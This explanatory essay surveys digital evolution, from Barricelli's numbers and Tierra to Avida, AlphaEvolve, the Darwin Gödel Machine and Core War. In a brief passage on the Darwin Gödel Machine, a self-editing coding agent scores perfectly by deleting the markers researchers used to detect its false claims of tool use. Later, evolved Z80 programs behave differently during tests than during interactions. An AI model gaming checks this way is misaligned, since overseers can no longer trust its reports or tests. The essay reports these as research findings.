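The limits did prevent a takeover. A newly formed copier may consist of many bytes that have never moved together, so its first complete copy can be a merger that breaks the limit. The computer then cancels the copy, and the copier remains alone. An experimenter who could detect only takeovers would see no sign of copying and could easily conclude that no copier had formed.

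These results therefore count most against the 2024 conclusion that interaction is a strong way to find replicators. They also remove the main support for the idea that small copiers must combine to make larger ones, at least for the first replicator in this soup. But interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread. In the random searches each program changed independently, so a copier could appear millions of times without leaving a descendant. The 2024 observation that takeovers happen without mutation also still holds.

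Knierim and colleagues still think that living things benefit greatly from recombining genes and from passing them between species, but they no longer think that joining BFF programs models either process well. The team had earlier proposed symbiosis as the lesson of the soup, so this is a substantial change of position, and it makes the rest of their evidence easier to trust.

### Every short program in Avida

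A study of Avida had already shown that copiers could turn up in random code without any interaction. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible program of eight instructions. Avida has 26 instructions, which gives 26⁸, or about 209 billion, programs of that length. Of these, 914 could replicate, or one in about 228 million. No program with seven instructions could, and earlier searches had found no replicators with five or six.

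The researchers converted this into a measure of how much of the program has to be right:

−log₂₆(914 ÷ 26⁸) ≈ 5.9.

Finding a copier by chance is as hard as getting 5.9 of the eight instructions right. All 914 copiers contain Avida's three instructions for reproduction, which set aside memory for an offspring, copy an instruction, and split the offspring off.

*From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 copiers in a random sample of a billion 15-instruction Avida programs, or about one in 17 million. Copiers are more common at this length than among the eight-instruction programs, probably because the essential instructions can sit in more places. Avida's designers had assumed that nobody would find a copier by chance. If the 15-instruction ancestor that researchers usually wrote by hand were the only copier of its length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second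 would need about 50,000 years to find it.

The odds of finding a copier in random code depend on the language as much as on the length. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) notes that the number of copiers in Avida depends on its instruction set, which has changed since 1993. *From Entropy to Information* notes that copiers would be very easy to find if one letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". Forth's one-byte copier comes fairly close to this extreme, and SUBLEQ is near the opposite one, where copiers are hard to find.

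The 2017 study could also examine how the copiers are related, which a random sample would miss. Nearly three-quarters belong to four large clusters, where changing one instruction often turns one copier into another. The copiers fall into two families, and no series of single changes leads between them without passing through a program that can't copy itself.

The copier that a population starts with can affect how it later evolves. C G and colleagues let each of the 914 copiers evolve separately in ten populations. Almost all became better at reproducing, but only members of one family evolved the ability to carry out new logical operations. In another 200 trials, they put ten copies of every copier into a single population. The three copiers that were fastest at the start became the ancestors of the winning population in 131 of these trials.

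If copying begins rarely, the first copier may by chance belong to a family that does not evolve new abilities, whereas if it begins often, many copiers compete and the fastest usually wins. In Avida the fastest copiers were also the ones that could evolve new abilities, but C G and colleagues accept that this might not be true in another system.

### Why the odds don't carry over to chemistry

The share of soups with a takeover depends on the programming language the researchers choose. It was 40% in BFF and nearly 100% in Forth, while no takeovers were observed in SUBLEQ. Nobody knows where the chemistry of the early Earth would fall in that range, so the BFF figure is not an estimate of how likely life was to begin on Earth. C G and colleagues think that chemical replicators are probably rarer among molecules than copiers are in Avida, but a planet has vastly more molecules and more time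 than any computer experiment.

Copying in the soup is also less constrained than copying in chemistry. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write copying as a chemical reaction in which a copier and its "food" become two copiers. Any program can serve as the food, because a computer can turn any byte into any other. A molecule can be built only from the atoms and smaller molecules around it, and building it usually takes energy. *Antikythera's Origins* acknowledges that BFF does not model energy.

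Self-copying programs also differ from cells in what they copy. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) observes that these programs reproduce a description of themselves, while the system that hosts them does the construction. In von Neumann's scheme, they do the job of the copying unit, B, and don't need the building unit, A. A BFF program can copy a byte with one instruction because a working processor is always there to carry it out. A cell has to make its own copying machinery, and the origin of that machinery is a large part of what chemists are trying to explain.

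C G and colleagues found copiers in separate clusters, and suggest that this pattern may nevertheless hold for the first replicators in chemistry. They point out that RNA molecules with useful functions show similar clusters. This is suggestive, but folding well or binding to something is not the same as self-copying. Chemists would have to map a set of RNA replicators in the same way to find out whether the pattern holds for them.

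## Where new variants come from

Once programs or molecules copy themselves, selection can improve them only if some of the copies differ. Suppose cooks copy recipes from each other. One cook may miscopy a quantity, which resembles a blind mutation. Another may combine the sauce from one recipe with the pasta from a second, much as living things combine genes. A third may cut the salt because guests complained, which is directed variation.

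### What blindness means in biology

Biologists call mutation blind because a mutation doesn't become more likely when it would help the organism. Some stretches of DNA still mutate more often than others, and stress can raise a bacterium's overall mutation rate.

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria become resistant to a virus that kills them through contact with it or through chance mutations beforehand. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few cells, then exposed them all to the virus and counted the resistant cells. If contact caused resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number. Chance mutations should have made the numbers vary widely, because a mutant that appears five divisions before the test leaves 32 resistant cells and one that appears at the last division leaves only one. The numbers did vary widely, so the mutations had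 happened before the virus made them useful.

Living things have some directed variation. Many bacteria can cut a short piece of DNA from an invading virus and insert it into their own genome, and their descendants use the piece to recognise and destroy the same virus. The virus therefore causes a heritable change that helps protect against it. But this requires elaborate machinery, which biologists explain by ordinary natural selection.

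### Barricelli's world of numbers

Living things also mutate, so it is hard to tell how much merging and crossing contribute to new variants. Barricelli therefore experimented with numbers. On 3 March 1953, he headed his first entry in the Princeton computer's logbook "Symbiogenesis problem", according to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (2014). In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) believe his 1954 paper was the first publication on experiments in computational evolution and artificial life.

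According to the abstract of the 2026 English translation, Barricelli thought that Darwin's principle could apply to numbers but couldn't by itself explain how a process like biological evolution begins. He proposed that genes were once independent and later joined together.

*Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (Barricelli, 1962) describes numbers that copy themselves and mutate when they collide. The fittest numbers survive, but they never become anything more than numbers. A gene with only two forms is similarly limited, since selection can only pick the better form. But *n* such genes together can form 2^*n* combinations, which for 1,000 genes is a number with 302 digits.

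To find out whether joining together would start a richer kind of evolution, he made his numbers depend on one another to reproduce. The 512 cells of his world formed a row with its ends joined in a circle. Each cell was empty or held a whole number, which Nautilus gives as between −18 and 18. Each number took up 8 bits, so the row filled a tenth of the computer's memory. Barricelli drew the starting numbers from a shuffled deck of cards, and the computer then worked out each new row from the one before:

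1. A number *n* moves *n* cells to the right, or to the left if it is negative.
2. If a different number *m* occupied the cell where *n* lands, a second copy of *n* goes *m* cells from where *n* started. If another number occupied that cell too, the copying can continue in the same way.
3. If two identical numbers land in one cell, one of them stays. If two different numbers land there, the cell is left empty or receives a new number, depending on the mutation rule.

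A row with a 2 in cell 1 and a 5 in cell 3 shows how this works.

| Generation | Cells with a 2 | Cell with the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5, 8, 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 18 |

The first 2 moves to cell 3, where the 5 was, so a second 2 goes to cell 6, five cells from the start. Without the 5, the 2 would move along the row forever and never multiply. The 5 never lands on another number, so there is still only one 5.

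Under one of Barricelli's rules, mutations came from collisions between numbers. When two different numbers collided below an empty cell, the computer measured the distance between the nearest numbers on either side of that cell. This distance became the new number, with a plus sign if those neighbours had the same sign and a minus sign if they did not. The rule involves no randomness, but the mutations are still blind in the biologist's sense, because the new number does not depend on whether it will be useful. Barricelli had also tried random mutations, with similar results.

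### What Barricelli saw

The numbers soon formed groups that reproduced as a unit, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms. In one demonstration without mutation, the numbers 5, 1 and −3 settled into the pattern 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. Once this pattern fills the row, the rules reproduce it exactly in every generation, shifted five cells to the right.

Neighbouring groups could also cross. When he placed 9, −11, 1, −7 to the left of 5, −11, 1, −3, the numbers that met at the border produced 5, −11, 1, −7, which has one distinctive number from each parent. Swapping the parents' positions gave the opposite combination, 9, −11, 1, −3. Crossing followed from the rules for moving and copying, without a rule of its own.

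One group lost its numbers one by one when it was alone. Next to a group made of 1 and −1, it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its neighbour, so Barricelli called it a parasite. Parasites were among his worst practical problems because they often killed their hosts and then died out. For the 1954 runs, he limited the simplest parasites to one reproduction per generation. Dyson quotes his remark that a dangerous one-gene parasite might then become a harmless or even useful partner.

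Barricelli deleted many numbers at random from about five neighbouring copies of one organism. None of the copies could have recovered alone, but together they restored the original pattern in a few generations, probably because different copies had lost different numbers.

Evolution also tended to stop in the larger runs. Within a few hundred generations, one primitive organism usually filled the whole row, and its numbers no longer collided in ways that produced new ones. Under some other mutation rules, the row became permanently disordered. Barricelli overcame both problems by using different mutation rules in different parts of the row. He also ran several worlds side by side and swapped stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between them every few hundred generations.

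With these changes, a run lasted 5,000 generations and produced adaptation. When he put an organism from generation 5,000 beside a relative from generation 1,800, the later one took over the entire row by the 24th generation. But he admitted he didn't fully understand why the method worked, and that later attempts usually failed unless he used the same combination of rules.

### Crossing against mutation

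Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, although mutations were much more frequent. According to Nautilus, Barricelli's explanation was that any single change to an already well-adapted organism tends to make it worse, so an improvement takes at least two changes together. If each change has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring by mutation, the two will occur together about once in a million attempts. Crossing with a neighbour that already has both changes can introduce them at once.

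This is a good reason to expect crossing to matter, but mutation is still important. Crossing can only rearrange numbers that are already there, and collisions had created nearly all the numbers in the later organisms. Barricelli gave both processes a central role.

His conclusion that mutation and selection alone are insufficient is harder to accept on this evidence. The numbers that never became complex followed different rules from those that did, so the two groups differed in more than one way. He also couldn't switch association off in the successful world, because the same rule let numbers reproduce and made them depend on one another. The experiments show that association can start an evolutionary process, but they don't rule out other ways of starting one.

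In *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Barricelli's system and released the code. Their runs again produced repeating patterns from a few scattered numbers. They also extended the rules to two dimensions, which Barricelli had discussed but apparently never tried. They note that he lacked the resources to check rigorously his claims about self-repair and other lifelike properties. They propose a test of self-repair, not yet carried out, that would hit an organism with a single stray number, varying its distance and value, and count how often the organism survives.

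Ashford and colleagues tested another of Barricelli's ideas, using simulated strands of the four DNA letters. In half the runs, strands could only grow one letter at a time. In the other half, they could also pair up, merge where they overlapped, and split into two. After up to 400 cycles, repeated sequences of six to eight letters were common in many runs with pairing and rare in the runs without it. However, pairing followed by splitting is a way of copying, and copying will produce repeated sequences whether or not strands merge. Separating the two effects would require a third set of runs, with copying but no merging.

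### Whether complexity grows mainly by merging

In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas extends his account of the soup to life in general and argues that life becomes more complex mainly through symbiogenesis. On this view, simple cells joined into complex ones, cells into bodies, and people and their machines into societies.

The best evidence is that mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's usable energy, and chloroplasts, which capture light in plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Nobody has found a series of small mutations that would have produced the same result. Ashford and colleagues also cite the book's observation that viral DNA takes up more of the human genome than protein-coding genes do. The usual estimates are about 8% and less than 2%. Most of this viral DNA has no known use, but a few viral genes help form the placenta, which supports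 the thesis better than the percentage does.

The thesis is weaker as a general rule. A merger can only join parts that already work, so something else must produce them. Animal bodies also fit the thesis poorly, because they grow from a single fertilised egg whose descendant cells stay together. Those cells form a new, more complex individual, but they bring no new genes to it, and their different roles had to evolve by other means.

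The digital soups once seemed to support the thesis strongly, but they now support it much less, because blocking mergers in BFF delayed the first replicator without preventing it. That result concerns only the first replicator, though, and Agüera y Arcas's claim is mostly about what happens afterwards. Barricelli's long run offers some evidence about that later stage, since one merger in it produced an organism in which the numbers of two species alternated. It survived for a long time, but relatives of one of the original species eventually drove it out, so the new organisms that mergers produce aren't necessarily better.

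Avida is a problem for Barricelli's stronger claim because its programs can evolve complex features through selection and errors in copying, without mating or merging. He could reply that an Avida program already consists of many instructions, and that he wanted to explain how such a string originates. That is a fair reply about the origin of life, but it gives much less support to the view that merging remains the main source of complexity later on.

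### Language models as a source of variation

Barricelli later gave his organisms a task. When two of them competed for the same place, they played a simple game called TacTix. Their numbers determined their moves, and the winner reproduced. According to Ashford and colleagues, the organisms' play improved over the generations. The changes were still blind, so the program had no way of directing them toward better moves.

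A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text and code, can make such proposals. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *AlphaEvolve*, put one in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version a score.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them to the language model with their scores.
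3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. A computer runs the new version and scores it.
5. The database keeps promising versions, including some that differ from the leaders, and the loop repeats.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 separate multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 shortcut twice reduces this to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and can be reused on larger tables. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Google reports that a scheduling rule the system found recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

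Both the quality of the language model's proposals and the build-up of selected changes matter to these results. To test whether evolution added much, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so that improvements could not accumulate, and the system did clearly worse. It also did worse with only a smaller language model. Crossing probably contributes too, because the model receives several earlier programs at once and can combine their ideas.

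In AlphaEvolve, the program that changes is separate from the system that changes it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed much of this separation in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent reads records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code, but the language model never changes. The researchers test the new agent and add it to an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can become a parent, though agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be chosen.

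After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the real software problems in one set of tasks, up from 20%, and 31% in another, up from about 14%. The system did worse when the same agent made the changes throughout, and also when only the latest agent could have offspring. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have lost that line.

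Depending on the test, directed variation can still raise the score without producing the intended improvement. In one trial, Zhang and colleagues wanted an agent to stop claiming that it had used tools when it had not. One of the new agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these false claims.

Later systems are mainly designed to waste fewer attempts. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones before testing them. It improved on AlphaEvolve's answer to a problem of packing 26 circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the system chooses parents by the scores of all their descendants so far. Biology has a similar distinction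 between an organism's success and its capacity to give rise to better organisms.

### Whether informed proposals break the parallel with Darwin

All these systems meet Lewontin's conditions, because their programs differ, new versions inherit most of their parents' code, and the test affects which ones have offspring. The conditions don't restrict where the differences come from, so a process with directed variation can still be natural selection in Lewontin's sense. Selection by a test that someone wrote is closer to breeding, but so was the selection of Holland's strings of 0s and 1s.

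Selection explains less of an adaptation when variation is directed. Darwin's theory accounts for well-adapted organisms without anyone knowing in advance what would work. If one blind change in a million helps, eliminating the other 999,999 explains nearly all of the adaptation, but if one informed proposal in ten helps, much of the explanation lies in whatever made the proposals so good. In the random searches for BFF replicators, for example, using knowledge of the language to choose bytes cut the number of tests needed by a factor of about 300.

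The Price equation can separate the contribution of selection from that of the process that proposes new variants. Suppose a population has two programs, which score 40 and 60, and only the better one reproduces. Selection raises the average from 50 to 60. If blind mutation gives the offspring an average of 55, the transmission term (the average change from parent to offspring) is −5 and the total gain is 5. If a language model's changes give them an average of 63, the term is +3 and the gain is 13. Blind mutation usually makes this term negative in a well-adapted population, so a term that stays positive is a sign that some of the improvement comes from the proposals.

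A defender of the full parallel could ask where the knowledge behind the proposals came from. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all real gains in knowledge ultimately come from blind variation and the selective retention of what works, and that this includes the shortcuts that later make the search less blind. The bacteria that store viral DNA are a good example. Language models fit Campbell's view less neatly, because they got their knowledge by gradient descent, which isn't blind. People may have discovered much of what is in the training text by trial and error, but that is a claim about human history, not about the program in the loop.

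Cultural evolution has always mixed the two kinds of variation. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), call it guided variation when people learn a practice, improve it through their own experience and pass on the improved version. Some cultural change is much blinder. Nia and colleagues (2015), in *The Evolution of Air Resonance Power Efficiency in the Violin and Its Ancestors*, measured the sound holes of hundreds of old instruments. The holes grew longer and narrower over the centuries, making the instruments more powerful. During the great period of violin-making in Cremona, the changes were small enough to have begun as accidents of craftsmanship, with makers then copying the instruments that sounded better. The measurements can't rule out that some makers lengthened the holes on purpose.

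Engineers also improved Butler's steam engines by copying, combining and deliberately redesigning earlier engines. AlphaEvolve automates part of this process. It draws its proposals from what people have written, and a person still decides what counts as better.

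## How digital populations build new functions and why they stall

In AlphaEvolve, a person writes the test that determines which programs have offspring. Thomas Ray, an American ecologist, built Tierra to see what programs would do without such a test. He argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that selection by a built-in test "can never be as creative as natural selection", because programs that compete freely will exploit one another in ways no programmer would think of. He was willing to call a system alive if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of things.

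### Parasites in Tierra

Ray wrote one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, and put it in a memory with room for about 60,000. The program finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It reserves a block of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and releases the copy to run on its own.

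The programs compete for processor time and memory. Each gets a small slice of time in turn. Once the memory is 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. It also flips bits at random, both in memory and during copying, so some offspring differ from their parents.

A program can't write in another's block but can read and run the code there, which made parasites possible. A change to one bit in the ancestor's copying routine turns the marker for that routine into the marker for the program's end. The altered program measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that length, which has no copying routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but if a complete program is nearby, the search for the missing routine finds the neighbour's, and the parasite uses it to copy itself. The parasite has little more than half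 as much code to copy as its host, so it can reproduce faster.

Ray describes the arms race that followed in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite, which soon died out when Ray placed it between two of them but could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite later got around the resistance. Other programs, the hyper-parasites, took over parasites' processors. Once a parasite had run a hyper-parasite's code, its processor held the hyper-parasite's address and length and copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. Smaller hyper-parasites then took over, although they could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. Finally, 27-instruction cheats settled between these neighbours and captured the processors that passed from one to the next.

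Ray designed none of this. He wrote the ancestor for debugging and gave it only the ability to copy itself. Tierra is therefore good evidence that competition among copiers can produce an ecology without further design. It is weaker evidence that complexity grows, because most of these programs succeeded by using less code. The smallest needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

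One long run did produce something more elaborate, a faster copying loop that used a technique human programmers call unrolling. The ancestor's loop performs six operations for each instruction it copies, and two of them only check whether the job is finished and jump back to the start. A program at the end of the run repeated the other four operations three times in each pass, so it needed 14 operations to copy three instructions instead of 18.

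In his longest runs, Ray gave neither small nor large programs an advantage. Programs 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them. Change continued in bursts, but program sizes stayed in this range in the runs he reported.

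### Steps towards a complex function in Avida

Tierra's programs got better at copying but never did anything else. In Avida, a program that performs certain calculations gets extra processor time, so it copies itself faster. Richard Lenski, the biologist who started the long-running *E. coli* populations, used Avida with Ofria and other colleagues in 2003 to study how a complex feature can evolve. Their paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, focuses on a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and gives a 1 wherever they match. With four bits, for example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001.

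Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, NAND, performs logic. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, the same rule as the basic unit in Turing's networks. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to input the numbers, move them and output the answer. The shortest version the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

Each population started from a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could perform none of the nine functions the experiment rewarded. Performing either of the two easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU, the most complex, multiplied it by 32.

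| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, with ten populations for each. At least one population evolved EQU in every case, so no particular simple function was necessary, but some of them had to be rewarded. The team examined the first program to perform EQU in one population and found that it needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so. It also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. Where only EQU was rewarded, selection did not favour keeping such pieces while the rest were missing.

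In the same population, 111 steps of mutation led from the ancestor to EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last harmful step destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting code, but the next mutation in one of them produced EQU.

Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation by reversing it in the first program that performed EQU, and the program lost the ability. A harmful mutation had come immediately before EQU in five of the 23 populations that evolved it, and in three of them EQU depended on that mutation. A less fit program usually leaves few descendants, but occasionally its lineage lasts long enough for another mutation to produce EQU.

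The experiment shows that blind mutation and selection can build a feature with dozens of interdependent parts. But the researchers chose rewards that rise in steps towards EQU, and how often nature rewards intermediate steps in this way is a separate question.

### Copying and calculating from random code

Lenski and colleagues started with a program that could already copy itself, and Avida sped up its copying whenever it solved a task. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026) instead starts with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80 processor, and doesn't speed up copying when a program solves a task. The programs are divided among 32 niches, each a grid with its own polynomial to evaluate, such as *n*² + *n*.

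In every epoch the computer changes a random byte in about one program in 64, then picks pairs of programs. It tests the first program of each pair on three values of *n* between 0 and 15. If all three answers are right, the pair interacts with a probability of 1 minus a penalty for the number of steps the program took, which lowers the probability to 0.7 for a program that uses all 512 permitted steps. If any answer is wrong, the probability is 0.3. As in the earlier soups, a program can reproduce only by writing itself over its partner, so a right answer never triggers copying. A program that solves its task but can't copy itself only interacts more often, and eventually a copier overwrites it.

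Copying and problem-solving nevertheless arose in the same programs within a million epochs. The first copiers filled all 32 bytes of a program, because they needed 16 pairs of instructions to copy it, and each pair moved only two bytes to the partner. As these copiers spread, they overwrote programs that had solved tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell. Copiers based on the Z80's block-copy instruction later replaced them. These can be as short as four bytes, which leaves 28 for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

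Compact copiers also won when the researchers removed the tasks, since a mutation usually hits one of the spare bytes and does no harm, but they took longer. The delay is a fairly strong result because without tasks every chosen pair interacted, which should have sped up evolution if it had any effect. The researchers then disabled the block-copy instruction. Under task pressure, a copier with a hand-built loop that copies one byte at a time took over instead. Without tasks, it had still not finished taking over after ten million epochs.

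In a minority of runs, the penalty for running time led to the evolution of programs that stopped early during tests but not during interactions, which saved steps without interfering with copying. These programs checked one of the processor's registers (small stores for numbers). During a test, the register holds *n*, which the researchers had put there as the input to a sum and which is rarely zero, whereas during an interaction it always holds zero.

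Contact between niches mattered most for the harder tasks. Normally 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, so code that worked in one niche could reach another. Without this contact, no niche solved anything beyond a linear formula such as 2*n*, and with 50% contact, performance on the harder tasks also fell. When the researchers instead gave the entire population one task at a time, each task had 32 times as many programs working on it, but these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all of them among the simplest.

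Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't help stalled populations, perhaps because a nearly correct number need not come from nearly correct code. A program needs a loop to multiply, and one that always outputs a number close to the answer may be no nearer to having a loop than a random program. However, programs in another niche, where the polynomial is easier, may already have a working loop.

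It was hard to guess which easy tasks would help. The researchers tried teaching one population *n*, then *n*², then *n*³ and so on, with poor results. A population taught a sequence that began 2*n*, *n*² + *n*, 2*n*² + *n* did much better on the harder tasks. The researchers found this sequence by tracing ancestry through runs that had already succeeded.

In one comparison, programs solved more of the hard tasks when the system copied them faithfully than when they had to evolve their own copying, because built-in copying left all 32 bytes free for calculation. Programs that had to copy themselves reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but they didn't find more solutions.

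### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

Selection pressure can come from rival programs as well as from tasks that people write. In the game Core War, two or more programs called warriors run in the same circular memory of about 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can make the others crash, for instance by scattering instructions that stop any program that runs them.

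Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve, because almost any random change breaks them. The game's language seems to have only about ten instructions, but he counted about 10¹¹ when he included the different numbers and settings each can contain, compared with 32 in Tierra. Other researchers did evolve Core War programs by random mutation, mostly for small memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to propose the changes.

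The procedure is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. It starts with one warrior, evolves a second that beats it, then evolves a third that does well against the first two together, and so on. A warrior earns points for every moment it is alive, and earns them faster when fewer others are alive. If one of two warriors dies halfway through a battle, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5.

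In each round, the program groups candidates by how much memory they use and how many threads they start. A thread is a separate point at which the computer runs a warrior's code. The program keeps the best candidate in each group, even in groups that do badly overall. When Kumar and colleagues made all candidates compete for one place instead, the results were clearly worse. Poor warriors, like the harmful mutations in Avida, can be steps towards good ones.

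Warrior programs were first evolved against single opponents. For 96% of 294 human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior could do so against only 28% of them, so each had mostly learned to beat the opponent it had trained on. When warriors instead had to beat a growing list of past champions, they became better against human-written opponents they had never met.

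The team then compared 96 runs that started from different warriors. They described each champion's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written opponents. Over the rounds, these scores became more alike across runs, although the code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this with convergent evolution in nature, where separate lineages evolve similar features, such as eyes, by different genetic routes.

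The effect is weak and appears only in statistics across many runs. The same language model proposed the changes in every run, which may have pushed the runs in similar directions. Some of the similarity may also arise because the warriors win most of their battles. Two warriors that each beat 90% of opponents can have different results against at most 20% of them, while two that each beat half could differ on every opponent. Warriors with high win rates would therefore look alike on this measure even if they fought in completely different ways.

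### How repeatable evolution is

Biologists have the same argument about life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that the history of life would turn out entirely differently if it started again. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, thinks that physical limits and natural selection leave few workable designs, so many would return. In *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, Solé, Kempes and colleagues lean towards Conway Morris's view, partly because a huge number of genetic sequences can produce the same molecular structure or function, so separate lineages can reach it by different paths.

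Lenski's bacteria provide evidence that both environment and history shape evolution. Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* reports that the 12 populations took many genetic routes to a similar outcome, which their shared environment determined. But after about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Lenski's group restarted this population from samples frozen along the way, and only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again.

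*Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) explains that two populations can be about equally fit while only one has the genetic background that a new ability requires. In 2016, another group grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, and the bacteria evolved the ability to use it many times, often in under 100 generations. The rarity of the change therefore depended on how strongly the environment favoured it, as well as on earlier mutations.

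| Population | What tended to repeat | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | large gains in growth | the mutations; use of citrate, in one population of 12 |
| Avida | EQU, in 23 populations of 50 | the route, from 51 to 721 steps; the instructions it needed, from 17 to 43 |
| Z80 programs | compact copiers replacing bulky ones | which niches supplied the steps to a solution |
| Core War warriors | scores against human opponents, slightly | the code |

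In all four cases, performance is more repeatable than the underlying code or genes. This is roughly what selection should produce, since it acts on what an organism or program does, not how it does it. But the compact copiers recur partly because the Z80's designers happened to include a block-copy instruction.

### How to tell whether evolution has stalled

Ray claimed in 1991 that Tierra's evolution was open-ended. Taylor and colleagues observe that nobody has agreed on criteria for judging such a claim. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a way to measure it in the 1990s. It works as follows:

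1. Give every type in the population a counter, and increase it for as long as the type survives.
2. Run a "shadow" population with births and deaths at the same times, but choose at random which individuals reproduce and die.
3. Find how high the counters go in the shadow, where types survive only by luck.
4. Count the new types in the real population that exceed this level.

Suppose no type lasts more than 500 generations in the shadow population, where survival depends only on luck. A type that lasts 2,000 generations in the real population has then probably survived because it is good at something. Evolution is still producing useful novelties as long as such types keep appearing, and it has stalled if they stop. Bedau and colleagues applied this method to families in the fossil record and found that significant new ones kept accumulating. They found no such pattern in the artificial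 systems they tested.

The method counts every persistent type the same, so it can't tell a new kind of organism from a slightly better version of an old one. Kumar and colleagues measure behaviour more directly, by how much the list of scores changes from one champion to the next. In their runs, this change shrank over time. The curve they fitted falls more and more slowly, dropping by the same amount between rounds 5 and 10, 10 and 20, and 20 and 40. This measure also has a weakness, because a population cycling through the same behaviours would show constant change but no progress. The researchers did find rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions, but 77% fewer when new warriors had to face the last ten champions instead of only the last one.

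### Why digital runs stall

Barricelli's numbers stopped evolving when one organism filled the row. Later systems stall for several other reasons, the simplest being that they run out of things to gain. An Avida program that performs all nine functions runs 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times faster than one that performs none. There is no tenth function, so it can then improve only by doing the same things more efficiently. Digital Red Queen seems to avoid this by adding rivals, but each new rival matters less than the one before, because the second champion makes up half of the opposition that the next warrior faces and the tenth makes up only a tenth.

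Populations sometimes stall with plenty of room for improvement because they lack intermediate steps that selection would keep. This happened to the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU and to the Z80 populations given a single hard task.

Size may also matter. Stepney (2023), in *Life as a Cyber-Bio-Physical System*, notes that evolutionary algorithms usually have much smaller populations and genomes than biology, and a poorer notion of fitness. Tierra's memory held about 375 copies of the ancestor, whereas one of Lenski's flasks holds several hundred million bacteria at the end of each day. Taylor and colleagues suspect that something more basic is missing, and would model energy and matter properly, along with how organisms and their surroundings affect each other. In nature, a new organism is also a new part of other organisms' environment. A tree provides food, shade and somewhere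 to nest, but a program that has evolved to perform EQU provides nothing comparable to its neighbours.

Some researchers think large language models can keep digital populations from stalling. A language model can propose a whole new mechanism, whereas random mutation makes small changes to existing code. It can also generate new tasks and select the interesting ones, so the tasks need not run out. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the ingredients for open-ended AI were already in place. They defined a system as open-ended, relative to an observer, if it keeps producing things that the observer can't predict but can learn from.

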